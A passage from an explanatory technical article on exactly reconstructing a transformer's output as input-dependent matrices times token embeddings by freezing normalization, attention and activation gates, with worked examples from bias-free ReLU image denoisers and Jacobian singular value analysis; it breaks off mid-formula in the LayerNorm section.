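# Exact linear reconstructions of a transformer's forward pass by freezing its gates

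## A transformer's output as a matrix times its input

An exact linear reconstruction of a transformer is a set of matrices, computed for one prompt, that give the network's output when they multiply its input. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, and they are far from linear. Doubling the input does not double the output, and a word's contribution depends on the words around it. For a single prompt, though, if we hold certain quantities inside the network at the values they had when it ran, only matrix multiplication and addition remain. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) did this for open models of up to 14 billion parameters and reconstructed their outputs with a relative error below one part in ten trillion.

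### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of Meta's smaller open models, an embedding is a list of 3,072 numbers. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the embeddings and $x$ is the whole set.

From then on every position in the prompt carries a vector of that same length through the layers. Researchers call it the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, and each layer adds to it: in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the state after a layer is the state before it plus one contribution from attention and one from a feed-forward network, usually called the MLP. OPEN-1B, a model that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could audit its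 training, has the usual arrangement. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, give each layer in two steps, which in slightly changed letters are

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{RMSNorm}(h')).$$

RMSNorm brings a vector to a standard size by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Without the learned constants, the vector (3, 4), whose root mean square is about 3.54, becomes about (0.85, 1.13), and so does (6, 8). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RMSNorm as a simplified form of the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. LayerNorm usually also adds a learned constant at the end.

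Attention moves information from one position to another. At each position, three learned matrices turn the normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, and divides each by a fixed number. Softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, then gives positive weights that add up to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result for position $i$ as

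$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_{OV}\, h_j ,$$

up to a change from row to column vectors. Here $a_{i,j}$ is the weight on position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ combines the matrix that makes values with the one that writes the result back to the residual stream. A layer runs several such units, called heads, side by side and adds up what they produce. Most current models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, so position affects the weights $a_{i,j}$ and leaves the values alone.

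The MLP works on each position separately. The gated version found in Llama-style models appears in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) as

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h],$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth curve, close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. So $W_{\text{up}}h$ is a plain matrix product, and a second quantity computed from the same $h$ scales each of its entries up or down.

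The transformer applies one more normalization after the last layer. The resulting vector at the final position is the output embedding, $y$. The unembedding matrix multiplies $y$ to give one score per word in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Linear reconstructions aim to reproduce $y$. Because the unembedding is a matrix, an exact linear formula for $y$ also gives one for the scores, but not for the probabilities.

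Many current models have no biases, meaning no additive constants in any layer. Donaghy and colleagues leave them out of OPEN-1B, and Ferrando and colleagues list Llama, PaLM and OLMo as models that do the same. A constant added in any layer would contribute a term to $y$ that multiplies no token's embedding. The standard description does not cover all current models, however. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, call hybrid architectures a mainstream choice, and one of their two baselines, Qwen3.5, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. Golden's recipe has no rule for Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running memory and has no softmax weights to hold fixed. The recipe still applies to their other baseline, OLMo3, whose sliding-window layers give zero weight to tokens beyond a certain distance.

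### Linear maps, Jacobians and singular values

A map is linear when each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the entries of the input, using the same weights for every input. The function $f(x) = 3x$ is linear, and so is multiplication by any fixed matrix. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, as in $f(x) = 3x + 2$.

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the rate at which output $r$ changes when input $c$ changes and the other inputs are held fixed. Because derivatives describe changes, multiplying a Jacobian by the input does not generally give the function's output. For example, the Jacobian of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is the row $(x_2, x_1)$, which is (5, 2) at the input (2, 5). Multiplying that row by the input gives 5 · 2 + 2 · 5 = 20, but the function's value is 10. For a transformer, it is convenient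 to have one Jacobian per token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) defines it as the derivative of the output vector with respect to that token's embedding, a square matrix with as many rows and columns as an embedding has entries.

In Llama 3.2 3B such a matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries, and a prompt of eight tokens comes with eight of them. Nobody can read that many numbers, so researchers turn to the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple pieces. As Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, set it out, the product of a matrix and a vector becomes

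$$A x = \sum_k s_k\, (v_k \cdot x)\, u_k .$$

Each piece of the matrix's singular value decomposition takes the component of $x$ along an input direction $v_k$ (a right singular vector), multiplies it by a singular value $s_k$, and outputs the result along a direction $u_k$ (a left singular vector). For example, the matrix that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(3x_2,\ 0.1x_1)$ has singular values 3 and 0.1, and the larger one links the second input coordinate to the first output coordinate. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, those values and their input and output directions approximate the whole matrix.

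### One matrix per token

Golden starts from the fact that every operation in the transformers described here has the form $A(x)\,x$, an input-dependent matrix times the input. RMSNorm divides a vector by a number computed from that same vector. Attention adds up value vectors with weights computed from queries and keys. The MLP scales the entries of $W_{\text{up}}h$ by factors computed from $h$. In each case, an input-dependent factor, called a gate, multiplies a signal that is otherwise linear. Freezing a gate means treating it as a constant equal to its value on the given input.

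For RMSNorm applied to the vector (3, 4), the gate is 1/3.54, or about 0.283. Freezing the gate turns normalization into multiplication by 0.283, which gives the correct output for (3, 4), (0.85, 1.13). For (6, 8), it gives (1.70, 2.26), which is twice the correct output.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head is small enough to write out in full. Let $N_j$ be the frozen normalization at position $j$, $a_j$ the frozen weight that the last position puts on position $j$, $N'$ the frozen normalization before the MLP, $M$ the MLP with its gates frozen, and $F$ the frozen final normalization. All of these except $a_j$ are matrices; $a_j$ is a single number. At the last position, attention and the MLP then give

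$$h' = x_n + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j W_{OV} N_j\, x_j, \qquad y = F\,(I + M N')\,h',$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of the residual stream that passes straight through. Substituting the formula for $h'$ into the formula for $y$ leaves a sum in which every term is some matrix times one token's embedding. For any token before the last, that matrix is $a_j F(I + MN')W_{OV}N_j$. The last token has the same expression plus $F(I + MN')$, because its embedding also travels down the residual stream without passing through attention.

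More layers make the matrices longer to write and change nothing else. Each new layer receives vectors that are already sums of matrices times embeddings, and with its gates frozen it returns vectors of the same kind. At the end

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(x)\, x_i .$$

The matrices $A_1(x), \dots, A_n(x)$ together make up the frozen map $A(x)$. Golden calls it the detached Jacobian, after the software command for treating a quantity as a constant when taking derivatives, and writes it $J^+$.

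Each term $A_i(x)\,x_i$ in this equation depends on the entire prompt, not only on token $i$. Golden's running example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The matrix for "bridge" multiplies only the embedding of "bridge", but the numbers in that matrix depend on the entire prompt. In the one-layer case, $a_j$ is a share of a softmax total to which every token contributes, and the gates in $M$ depend on the mixture that attention produces. Replacing "Marin" with "Paris" changes the matrix for "bridge", although the embedding of "bridge" stays the same. Some of the influence of "Marin" may therefore come through the gates in the matrix for "bridge", and the separate term for "Marin" does not include that influence.

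### What "linear" means here

People use the word "linear" for three properties of very different strength, and functions of a single number are enough to tell them apart.

The function $3z$ is linear everywhere because the same multiplier, 3, works for every $z$. A transformer with this property would barely work as a language model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the case with no layers, in which the unembedding directly follows the embedding. At best, such a model can approximate how often one token follows another.

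ReLU multiplies its input $z$ by 1 when $z$ is positive and by 0 when $z$ is negative, so it is linear on each side of zero. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes the input space of a ReLU network as divided into regions, each with its own affine map, which depends on which neurons are above their thresholds. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Without biases, the affine maps become linear, as Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues note for image denoisers in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). A matrix computed at one input of a bias-free network is therefore correct for every other input in the same region.

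SiLU, by contrast, equals a linear map only at one point at a time. At $z = 2$ it returns 1.76, which is 0.88 times 2, so multiplying by 0.88 matches it exactly there. At $z = 3$ SiLU returns 2.86, but the frozen multiplier gives 2.64. The multiplier doesn't stay correct on any interval around 2, however short. The same limit applies to a transformer that contains SiLU. Golden calls this "pointwise linear".

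The terminology took time to settle. Golden's paper appeared in May 2025 with "locally linear" in its title, which most readers would take to mean that the matrices hold in a neighborhood around the input. When *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in October 2025, the title used "equivalent linear mappings" instead, and the text used pointwise linearity. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), which Golden co-wrote that same month, distinguishes piecewise from pointwise linearity under a heading that still uses "locally linear".

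Golden does not consider the missing neighborhood much of a loss, because a language model's inputs are embeddings of actual tokens and no prompt contains a vector a short distance from "bridge". This is true, but the nearest inputs that do occur are other prompts, and the matrices have to be recomputed for each one. Matrices that are exact for one prompt therefore cannot be used to predict what the model will do with another.

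### Where the idea comes from

The equation builds on two earlier lines of work. Mohan and colleagues removed the additive constants from ReLU image denoisers and found that each output was then exactly the network's Jacobian times the noisy image. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that in small transformers without MLPs or normalization, the word scores are a linear function of the tokens when the attention weights are frozen. Golden combined the two and added the gated activations and normalization layers of full-size language models.

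Arcadia Science describes the result as trading an extremely difficult mathematical problem, the nonlinear network, for a "challenging data problem", a large collection of linear models with one for each input. The group also concedes that it is open to debate whether a linear model is the right ideal of interpretability. The frozen map matches the output because it contains the gates, and running the network is the only way to get them. So although the arithmetic is correct, it is much less clear how much such an equation explains about the model it came from.

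## Bias-free ReLU networks, whose own Jacobian rebuilds the output

A network with ReLU activations and no biases needs no freezing, because its output equals its ordinary Jacobian $J(x)$ times its input $x$. Researchers have studied this case most closely in image denoisers, where the Jacobian has proved unusually easy to interpret.

### Scaling and Euler's theorem

Doubling a positive number doubles what ReLU returns, and doubling a negative number leaves the result at zero. Matrix multiplication also doubles its output when its input doubles. A network that only alternates these two operations therefore satisfies, at any depth,

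$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0.$$

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree one. A bias in any layer would break this property, because the bias stays the same size when the input grows. Mohan and colleagues point out that skip connections, which add or concatenate the outputs of different layers, preserve the property.

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions turns this fact about scaling into one about derivatives. Differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to $\alpha$. The chain rule gives $J(\alpha x)\,x$ on the left, and the right side becomes $f(x)$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves

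$$J(x)\,x = f(x).$$

The derivation only requires that $f$ has a derivative at $x$, which rules out inputs that put some ReLU exactly at zero. The same steps also explain why the Jacobian of $x_1x_2$ times the input gave 20 when the function's value was 10. Doubling both inputs quadruples $x_1x_2$, so its degree is two and $J(x)\,x = 2f(x)$.

### A network with three hidden units

Take two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs:

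$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_3 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2),$$

$$y_1 = h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3, \qquad y_2 = -h_1 + h_2 + 3h_3.$$

At the input (3, 1) the three sums inside the ReLUs are 2, 4 and −1. Units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off, so the outputs are 2 + 8 = 10 and −2 + 4 = 2. Without unit 3 the formulas shrink to $y_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = 2x_2$, which gives

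$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The same matrix works at (4, 1), where the same units are on and the output is (13, 2). It fails at (3, 2), where unit 3 switches on. The network returns (12, 7) there, but the old matrix gives (11, 4). The correct matrix at (3, 2) has rows (2, 3) and (−3, 8).

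The linear region around (3, 1), where units 1 and 2 stay on and unit 3 stays off, is an infinite wedge with its tip at the origin. Bias-free networks always have regions of this kind, because multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't switch any unit on or off. For an image, the same matrix therefore still applies when all the pixel values are multiplied by the same positive number.

The network's Jacobian at an input reproduces the output there because the network is homogeneous of degree one. The same Jacobian works throughout a region of inputs because ReLU is piecewise linear. The length of a vector, $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, is also homogeneous of degree one, but it is not piecewise linear. Its Jacobian at (3, 4) is the row (0.6, 0.8), which gives the correct length, 5, when applied to (3, 4). Applied to (4, 3), the same row gives 4.8, although the length is still 5.

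*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (Saied and Fleuret, 2026) makes any network homogeneous of degree one by adding a wrapper. The wrapper subtracts an image's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs the network on the result, and then undoes both steps. When the network is SwinIR, a transformer denoiser with softmax attention and LayerNorm, the wrapped network's output equals its Jacobian at the image times the image, without freezing any gates. That matrix is only guaranteed to reproduce the output for that image and for copies that differ in overall brightness or contrast. The wrapper also changes the function the network computes, and Saied and Fleuret train their denoisers with it in place, so the method can't produce such a matrix for a finished language model.

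### What biases add

Suppose the three hidden units have biases of 1, −2 and −1. At (3, 1) the same units are on, and the output is now (7, −1). The Jacobian has not changed and still gives (10, 2). The difference, (−3, −3), comes from the biases of the two active units after the second layer has weighted them. In general

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x + b(x),$$

where Mohan and colleagues call $b(x)$ the net bias. It varies with the input, because a unit's bias counts only while the unit is on.

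Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divide the net bias among the individual biases. They treat the biases as extra inputs. Scaling the inputs and the biases together scales the output, so Euler's theorem applies again, and for a single output

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

For $y_1$ in the example, the derivatives with respect to the three biases are 1, 2 and 0, so the biases contribute 1, −4 and 0. Adding these to the 10 from the inputs gives 7. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input and bias parts together the full gradient. They also count the running averages stored in normalization layers as biases, and found these were often much larger than the explicit biases.

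They needed the extra terms because of a conflict they had proved for saliency maps, which give each input one importance score. For piecewise linear networks in general, these scores cannot both recover the output and stay constant throughout a linear region. The plain gradient stays constant but leaves out the biases. For example, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has output 1 and gradient 0 at $x = 2$, so the input gets no credit and the full gradient assigns the whole output to the constant outside the ReLU. Bias-free ReLU networks avoid the conflict because their gradient is constant in each region and also recovers the output.

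Removing the explicit biases isn't enough to make a network with smooth activations equal its Jacobian times its input. At an input of 2, SiLU returns 1.76, but its derivative times the input is 1.09 × 2 = 2.18. Srinivas and Fleuret would count the difference of −0.42 as an implicit bias. Thiry and Guth (2024) overlook this in *Classification-Denoising Networks* when they write that their denoiser equals its Jacobian times its input because it has no biases. The denoiser uses GELU, a smooth activation much like SiLU, and a normalization computed from the current image, and neither is homogeneous of degree one.

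### Noise levels outside the training range

Mohan and colleagues removed biases because denoisers worked well on the noise levels in their training data and badly on others. To find out why, they split the output of DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser, into its linear part and its net bias. They measured noise by its standard deviation $\sigma$ on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. When the network was trained on levels from 0 to 100, the net bias was small throughout. When it was trained on 0 to 55 or 0 to 30, the net bias was small inside that range and grew very rapidly beyond it, which is also where the denoising failed.

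They then compared four architectures with and without additive constants: DnCNN, a recurrent network, a UNet and a simplified DenseNet. They trained on 400 photographs and tested on 68 others. At noise levels within the training range, the two versions did about equally well. Outside it, all four ordinary networks deteriorated sharply, while the bias-free versions all kept working. For example, when both versions of DnCNN were trained on noise levels up to 10 and tested at 90, the ordinary network performed poorly and the bias-free one matched the state of the art. The bias-free networks also worked on uniform noise after training on Gaussian noise, but they had no advantage on unseen amounts of blur.

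Homogeneity explains only part of this. It guarantees that a denoiser handles an image and its noise correctly when both are scaled by the same factor, but heavier noise on the same image changes the ratio between them. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their observations don't fully explain the generalization. Saied and Fleuret offer a likely explanation for networks that also ignore overall brightness. Patches of a photograph differ greatly in contrast, so after normalization a faint patch in light noise resembles a strong patch in heavy noise. They measured the distance between noisy and clean versions of each patch after normalization. The range containing the central 95% of distances at a training noise of 10 covered 88% of patches at a noise of 50, while the same range for a training noise of 50 covered 19% of patches at a noise of 10. Consistent with this, their denoisers generalized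 better to heavier noise than to lighter noise.

The result also held in a newer design. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) trained a 0.82-million-parameter network on noise up to about 64 and tested it at 200. The network raised the signal-to-noise measure from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels, cutting the mean squared error by a factor of about eighteen. Markou trained no version with biases, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. Markou also clipped the noisy pixels to the valid range before denoising, which makes heavy noise easier to remove.

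### Batch normalization with a fixed variance

Mohan and colleagues had to modify DnCNN's batch normalization, which normally subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. They dropped the subtraction and the added constant and kept the scaling.

The remaining division could still break homogeneity. If the layer computed the standard deviation from the image it was processing, it would return the same output for a doubled image, as RMSNorm does. Batch normalization computes the divisor from each batch of images during training, but afterwards it uses a stored average. Markou, whose denoiser has a layer of the same kind, points out that dividing by a stored number is linear, so the trained network is exactly homogeneous, although the network in training is not. Markou checked this by comparing the output for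 a scaled image with the scaled output for the original image. The relative difference was zero when the scaling factor was a power of two and below 0.0001 for other factors. A single LayerNorm raises it to about 0.9.

Golden describes the layer of Mohan and colleagues as one that disconnects the variance from the gradient computation, and used it as the model for handling RMSNorm in language models. The layer is therefore the direct forerunner of freezing. The trained denoiser divides by the same stored number for every image, so treating that number as a constant is correct, and the Jacobian is still the true derivative. RMSNorm, however, computes its divisor from the current input, so freezing the divisor ignores its dependence on that input.

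### Rows as filters

In a bias-free denoiser, each output pixel is one row of the Jacobian times the noisy image. The row holds one weight per noisy pixel and can be displayed as an image. Mohan and colleagues found that the weights in each row summed to one, so every output pixel was a weighted average, though a few weights were negative. In smooth areas, the average covered a broad patch. Near an edge, it followed the edge and excluded pixels from the other side. As the noise grew, the averages covered more pixels. The networks learned these properties from data alone, though engineers had been designing filters with them by hand for decades.

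Birnie and Ravasi (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Driven Mask Design for Self-Supervised Seismic Denoising*, used rows of the Jacobian to choose which input points to hide from a denoising network. They first trained a bias-free UNet to predict each point of a seismic recording from its neighbors. This removes random noise, but when the noise at neighboring points is correlated, the network learns to reproduce it. They took 1,000 rows of the Jacobian, cut a window of 31 by 31 points around each predicted point, and averaged the absolute weights. When the noise was correlated in time, the large weights lay along the predicted point's trace (the record from a single sensor). They then trained a new network with the heavily weighted points hidden, and it suppressed the noise in synthetic data and two field surveys. A more recent method, *JaRS* (2026), uses sums over the rows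 to locate parts of an image that a generator has memorized.

### Singular vectors as a subspace

Mohan and colleagues also computed the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian for ten images of 40 by 40 pixels, at a noise level of 50. Most of each Jacobian's 1,600 singular values were close to zero, so the network was discarding most directions in image space. For the rest, the input and output directions were nearly the same. The network was roughly projecting the noisy image onto a small subspace that depended on the image. When displayed as pictures, the directions it kept showed features of the clean image, and those it discarded looked like noise.

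The sum of the squared singular values, $\sum_k s_k^2$, measures how much noise gets through the matrix, and the researchers used it as the effective dimension $d$ of the subspace. On average $d$ fell in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The clean image lay almost entirely inside the subspace, so nearly all the remaining error was noise that had passed through:

$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \sigma^2 d \propto \sigma.$$

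Doubling the noise should therefore double the error, whereas projecting onto a fixed subspace would quadruple it. The measured denoising curves agreed with the predicted doubling, even for networks trained only on noise up to 10. A property of the matrices thus explained the network's performance across noise levels, which reconstructing individual outputs could not do.

### Shrinkage in a basis that follows the image

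Kadkhodaie and colleagues took the near match between input and output directions a step further. If the Jacobian is symmetric, both sets of directions can be replaced by its eigenvectors $e_k$, and the denoiser becomes

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k \cdot y)\, e_k .$$

In this equation, the network splits the noisy image $y$ into components, multiplies each by a factor $\lambda_k$, and adds up the results. An ideal shrinkage rule with access to the clean image would use the factor $c^2/(c^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $c$ is the size of the clean image's component. With $\sigma = 1$, it would keep 90% of a component of size 3 and 10% of a component of size 1/3. In a trained denoiser, both the factors and the eigenvectors depend on the noisy image.

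Theory suggests that the Jacobian should be symmetric. For the denoiser that minimizes mean squared error, the Jacobian is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, divided by $\sigma^2$. Covariance matrices are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions in which the clean image is still most uncertain.

In a network trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the eigenvectors were wave patterns that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, with finer waves at smaller $\lambda_k$. The researchers called this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generated nearly identical new images from the same starting noise, so which photographs they were trained on had little effect on what they learned.

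The waves could still have come from the subject matter, so the researchers checked with artificial images. They began with images of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, for which mathematicians had already shown that a basis of this kind is close to optimal. The networks learned such a basis, and their results improved at nearly the best possible rate as noise fell.

Images of disks were a harder test. The images differed only in the disk's position (two numbers), its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background, so for weak noise an ideal denoiser would keep five directions and discard the rest. The network kept those five, but it also kept extra waves along the disk's edge and across the background, and more of them as the noise decreased. Noise passing through these extra directions made its denoising measurably worse than the optimum. When the researchers scrambled the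 pixels of every face in the same way, which destroys contours and smooth areas, performance fell substantially. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the networks tend to use such waves whether or not they suit the images.

The Jacobian does not show how a network's units produce the waves. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in a much simpler denoiser. Each unit responds to a short edge at a particular position and angle, and a learned matrix connects the units. The denoiser's Jacobian splits into the edge patterns, a record of which units are on, and the connections. A small change to the image passes only through active units and spreads from them to other active units, mostly ones whose edges line up, so separate pieces of a contour end up in one eigenvector. This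 denoiser has thresholds, which act as biases, so its Jacobian describes sensitivity but does not rebuild the output. The explanation also relied on the network's weights and structure, which nobody could have recovered from the Jacobian alone.

### Why the matrix is readable in denoisers

Because a denoiser maps images to images, the rows and singular vectors of its Jacobian are also images, and anyone can see whether one shows an edge, a smooth patch or noise. With a language model, people have to match a vector to words before they can interpret it.

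The Jacobian is also the true derivative, so each entry gives the output's sensitivity to a pixel as well as that pixel's weight in the output. If a row has a weight of 0.2 for a noisy pixel, that pixel contributes 0.2 times its value to the output. Brightening it slightly also changes the output by 0.2 times the increase, as long as no ReLU switches. Mohan and colleagues caution that small changes to an image do switch some ReLUs, so this interpretation is very local. But unlike a pointwise linear map, the matrix also holds for the other images that leave the same ReLUs on.

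The evidence that input and output directions match is weaker. Markou measured the asymmetry of the new denoiser's Jacobian as the size of $J - J^{\mathsf{T}}$ relative to $J$, which is 0 for a symmetric matrix and at most 2, and got 0.93. Mohan and colleagues had compared only the directions with non-negligible singular values, in other architectures, so both findings can be right. Still, symmetry needs to be checked for each network before using an eigenvector analysis that relies on it. Thiry and Guth avoid this problem by building their denoiser from the gradient of a single function, which makes the Jacobian exactly symmetric. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues again show features of the image, and those with the smallest show noise.

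Convolution may also partly explain the clear patterns. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports that a similar analysis of transformer-based image generators found no obvious exploitable regularities in the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues seem more informative for transformers. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three transformer generators and finds larger Jacobian eigenvalues in those that made better images, although denoising error did not clearly rank the three. Those generators are not bias-free, so their Jacobians describe how strongly they respond to small input changes but do not rebuild their outputs.

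## Freezing activations, normalization and attention one by one

Smooth activations, normalization and attention are not homogeneous of degree one, so each needs a frozen gate before a single matrix can reconstruct a transformer's output. The factor to freeze is usually obvious from the formula, but not in the gated MLPs of current language models, where different choices give different matrices.

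### Activations

Swish is another name for SiLU, and its formula is already a product:

$$\text{Swish}(z) = z\cdot\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid, $\sigma$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Golden freezes its value, the gate, and lets the other factor, $z$, vary. At $z = 2$ the gate is 0.8808, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct output, 1.7616. At $z = -1$ the gate is 0.2689 and the output is −0.2689.

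GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, uses a common approximation that has the same form:

$$\text{GELU}(z) \approx z\cdot \tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\left(z+0.044715\,z^3\right)\right]\right).$$

Everything after the first $z$ is the gate. At $z = 2$ it is 0.9773, and the output is 1.9546. (Golden's appendix gives the constant as 0.44715, a misprint.)

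In both cases the gate is $f(z)/z$, the output divided by the input. This is the secant slope, the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve. The same division gives a gate for any activation that returns zero at zero, even if its formula has no factor of $z$. For example, the hyperbolic tangent of 2 is 0.9640, so its gate there is 0.4820. For ReLU the gate is 1 or 0, the same as the derivative, which is why the bias-free denoisers needed no freezing.

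If an activation $f$ does not return zero at zero, its gate $f(z)/z$ grows without bound near zero and is undefined at zero. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, returns 0.698 at $z = 0.01$, so its gate there is 69.8. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, which tested four small digit classifiers with different activations. An attribution method that multiplies by $f(z)/z$ gave no meaningful result for the networks with sigmoid or softplus units, because it assigned most of the credit to a few pixels. Swish and GELU avoid the problem because their gates approach their derivative at zero, which is 0.5 for both.

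A layer applies the activation to each entry of a vector, and each entry has its own gate, so the frozen layer is a diagonal matrix $D(h)$ with the secant slopes along its diagonal. A two-layer MLP without biases, $W_2 f(W_1 h)$, becomes $W_2 D(h) W_1 h$.

Like the secant, the tangent at $z = 2$ gives 1.7616 there, but its slope is 1.09, so it also needs a constant of −0.42. The secant needs no constant because it passes through the origin. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) uses tangents and collects their constants, along with the model's biases, in a separate vector.

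### Gated MLPs

The gated MLP of Llama-style models multiplies $\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}h)$ entry by entry with $W_{\text{up}}h$, a combination called SwiGLU. Both factors depend on $h$. In the first version of the paper, Golden freezes the entire Swish factor, including the matrix product inside it, and leaves $W_{\text{up}}h$ variable. If $D(h)$ is now the diagonal matrix with the entries of $\text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}h)$ along its diagonal, the frozen MLP is

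$$W_{\text{down}}\,D(h)\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

Suppose one hidden unit receives 2 from $W_{\text{gate}}h$ and 3 from $W_{\text{up}}h$. Its gate is Swish(2) = 1.7616, and its output is 1.7616 × 3 = 5.2848. Swish gates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A large positive input produces a large gate, and a moderately negative input can produce a gate as low as −0.28, which reverses the sign of the unit's signal.

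Freezing only the sigmoid, as in plain Swish, would not work here. The unit's output would then be 0.8808 times the product of two variable signals, whose values are 2 and 3. This product has degree two, so the derivative times the input gives 10.57, twice the correct output, as with $x_1x_2$.

Golden writes that Qwen 3 uses Swish and Gemma 3 uses GELU, and the later version spells out only the rules for those plain activations. Both models actually have gated MLPs like Llama's, except that Gemma's use GELU instead of Swish. If Golden had applied the plain rules to them, the derivative would have counted every MLP's output twice, and the reconstruction could not have matched the output of Qwen 3 14B to thirteen decimal places. Golden must therefore have frozen one whole factor in these models too. The natural guess is the activation, as in the rule for Llama, but the small error can't confirm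 it, because freezing $W_{\text{up}}h$ and the sigmoid instead gives a different matrix that is just as exact.

### Normalization

With its learned constants $g$ written out, RMSNorm is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{g \odot h}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_k h_k^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Golden freezes $r$ and leaves the $h$ in the numerator variable, so the layer becomes a diagonal matrix with entries $g_k/r$. (The paper's formula refers to a variance under the square root. In RMSNorm that quantity is the mean of the squares, with no mean subtracted first.)

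For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square $r$ is 3.5355, and without learned constants the frozen matrix is 0.2828 times the identity. With learned constants of 2 and 0.5, the diagonal entries become 0.5657 and 0.1414, and the output becomes (1.6971, 0.5657).

Freezing the denominator lets us split a normalized vector among the tokens that contributed to it. Suppose that (3, 4) is the sum of (3, 0) from one token and (0, 4) from another. Dividing both parts by the frozen denominator, 3.5355, gives (0.8485, 0) and (0, 1.1314), which add up to the correct result. Dividing each part by its own root mean square would give (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), and their sum would be wrong.

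But the shared denominator also makes each token's part depend on the other tokens' contributions. If the second token contributed (0, 8) instead, $r$ would rise to 6.04, and the first token's part would shrink from 0.85 to 0.50 although its own contribution had not changed. The frozen map for the new input would contain the new denominator, but the first token's matrix would not show that the second token caused the reduction.

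LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries. That step needs no freezing, because it is multiplication by a fixed matrix. For a vector with two entries the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and in general it is the identity minus a matrix whose entries are all $1/d$. It turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5). The standard deviation is 0.5, so LayerNorm returns (−1, 1) before its learned constants come in. Freezing the standard deviation gives the matrix $C/0.5$, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which produces (−1, 1) from (3, 4). The complete layer, with standard deviation $s$, learned multipliers $\gamma$ and learned constants $\beta$, is

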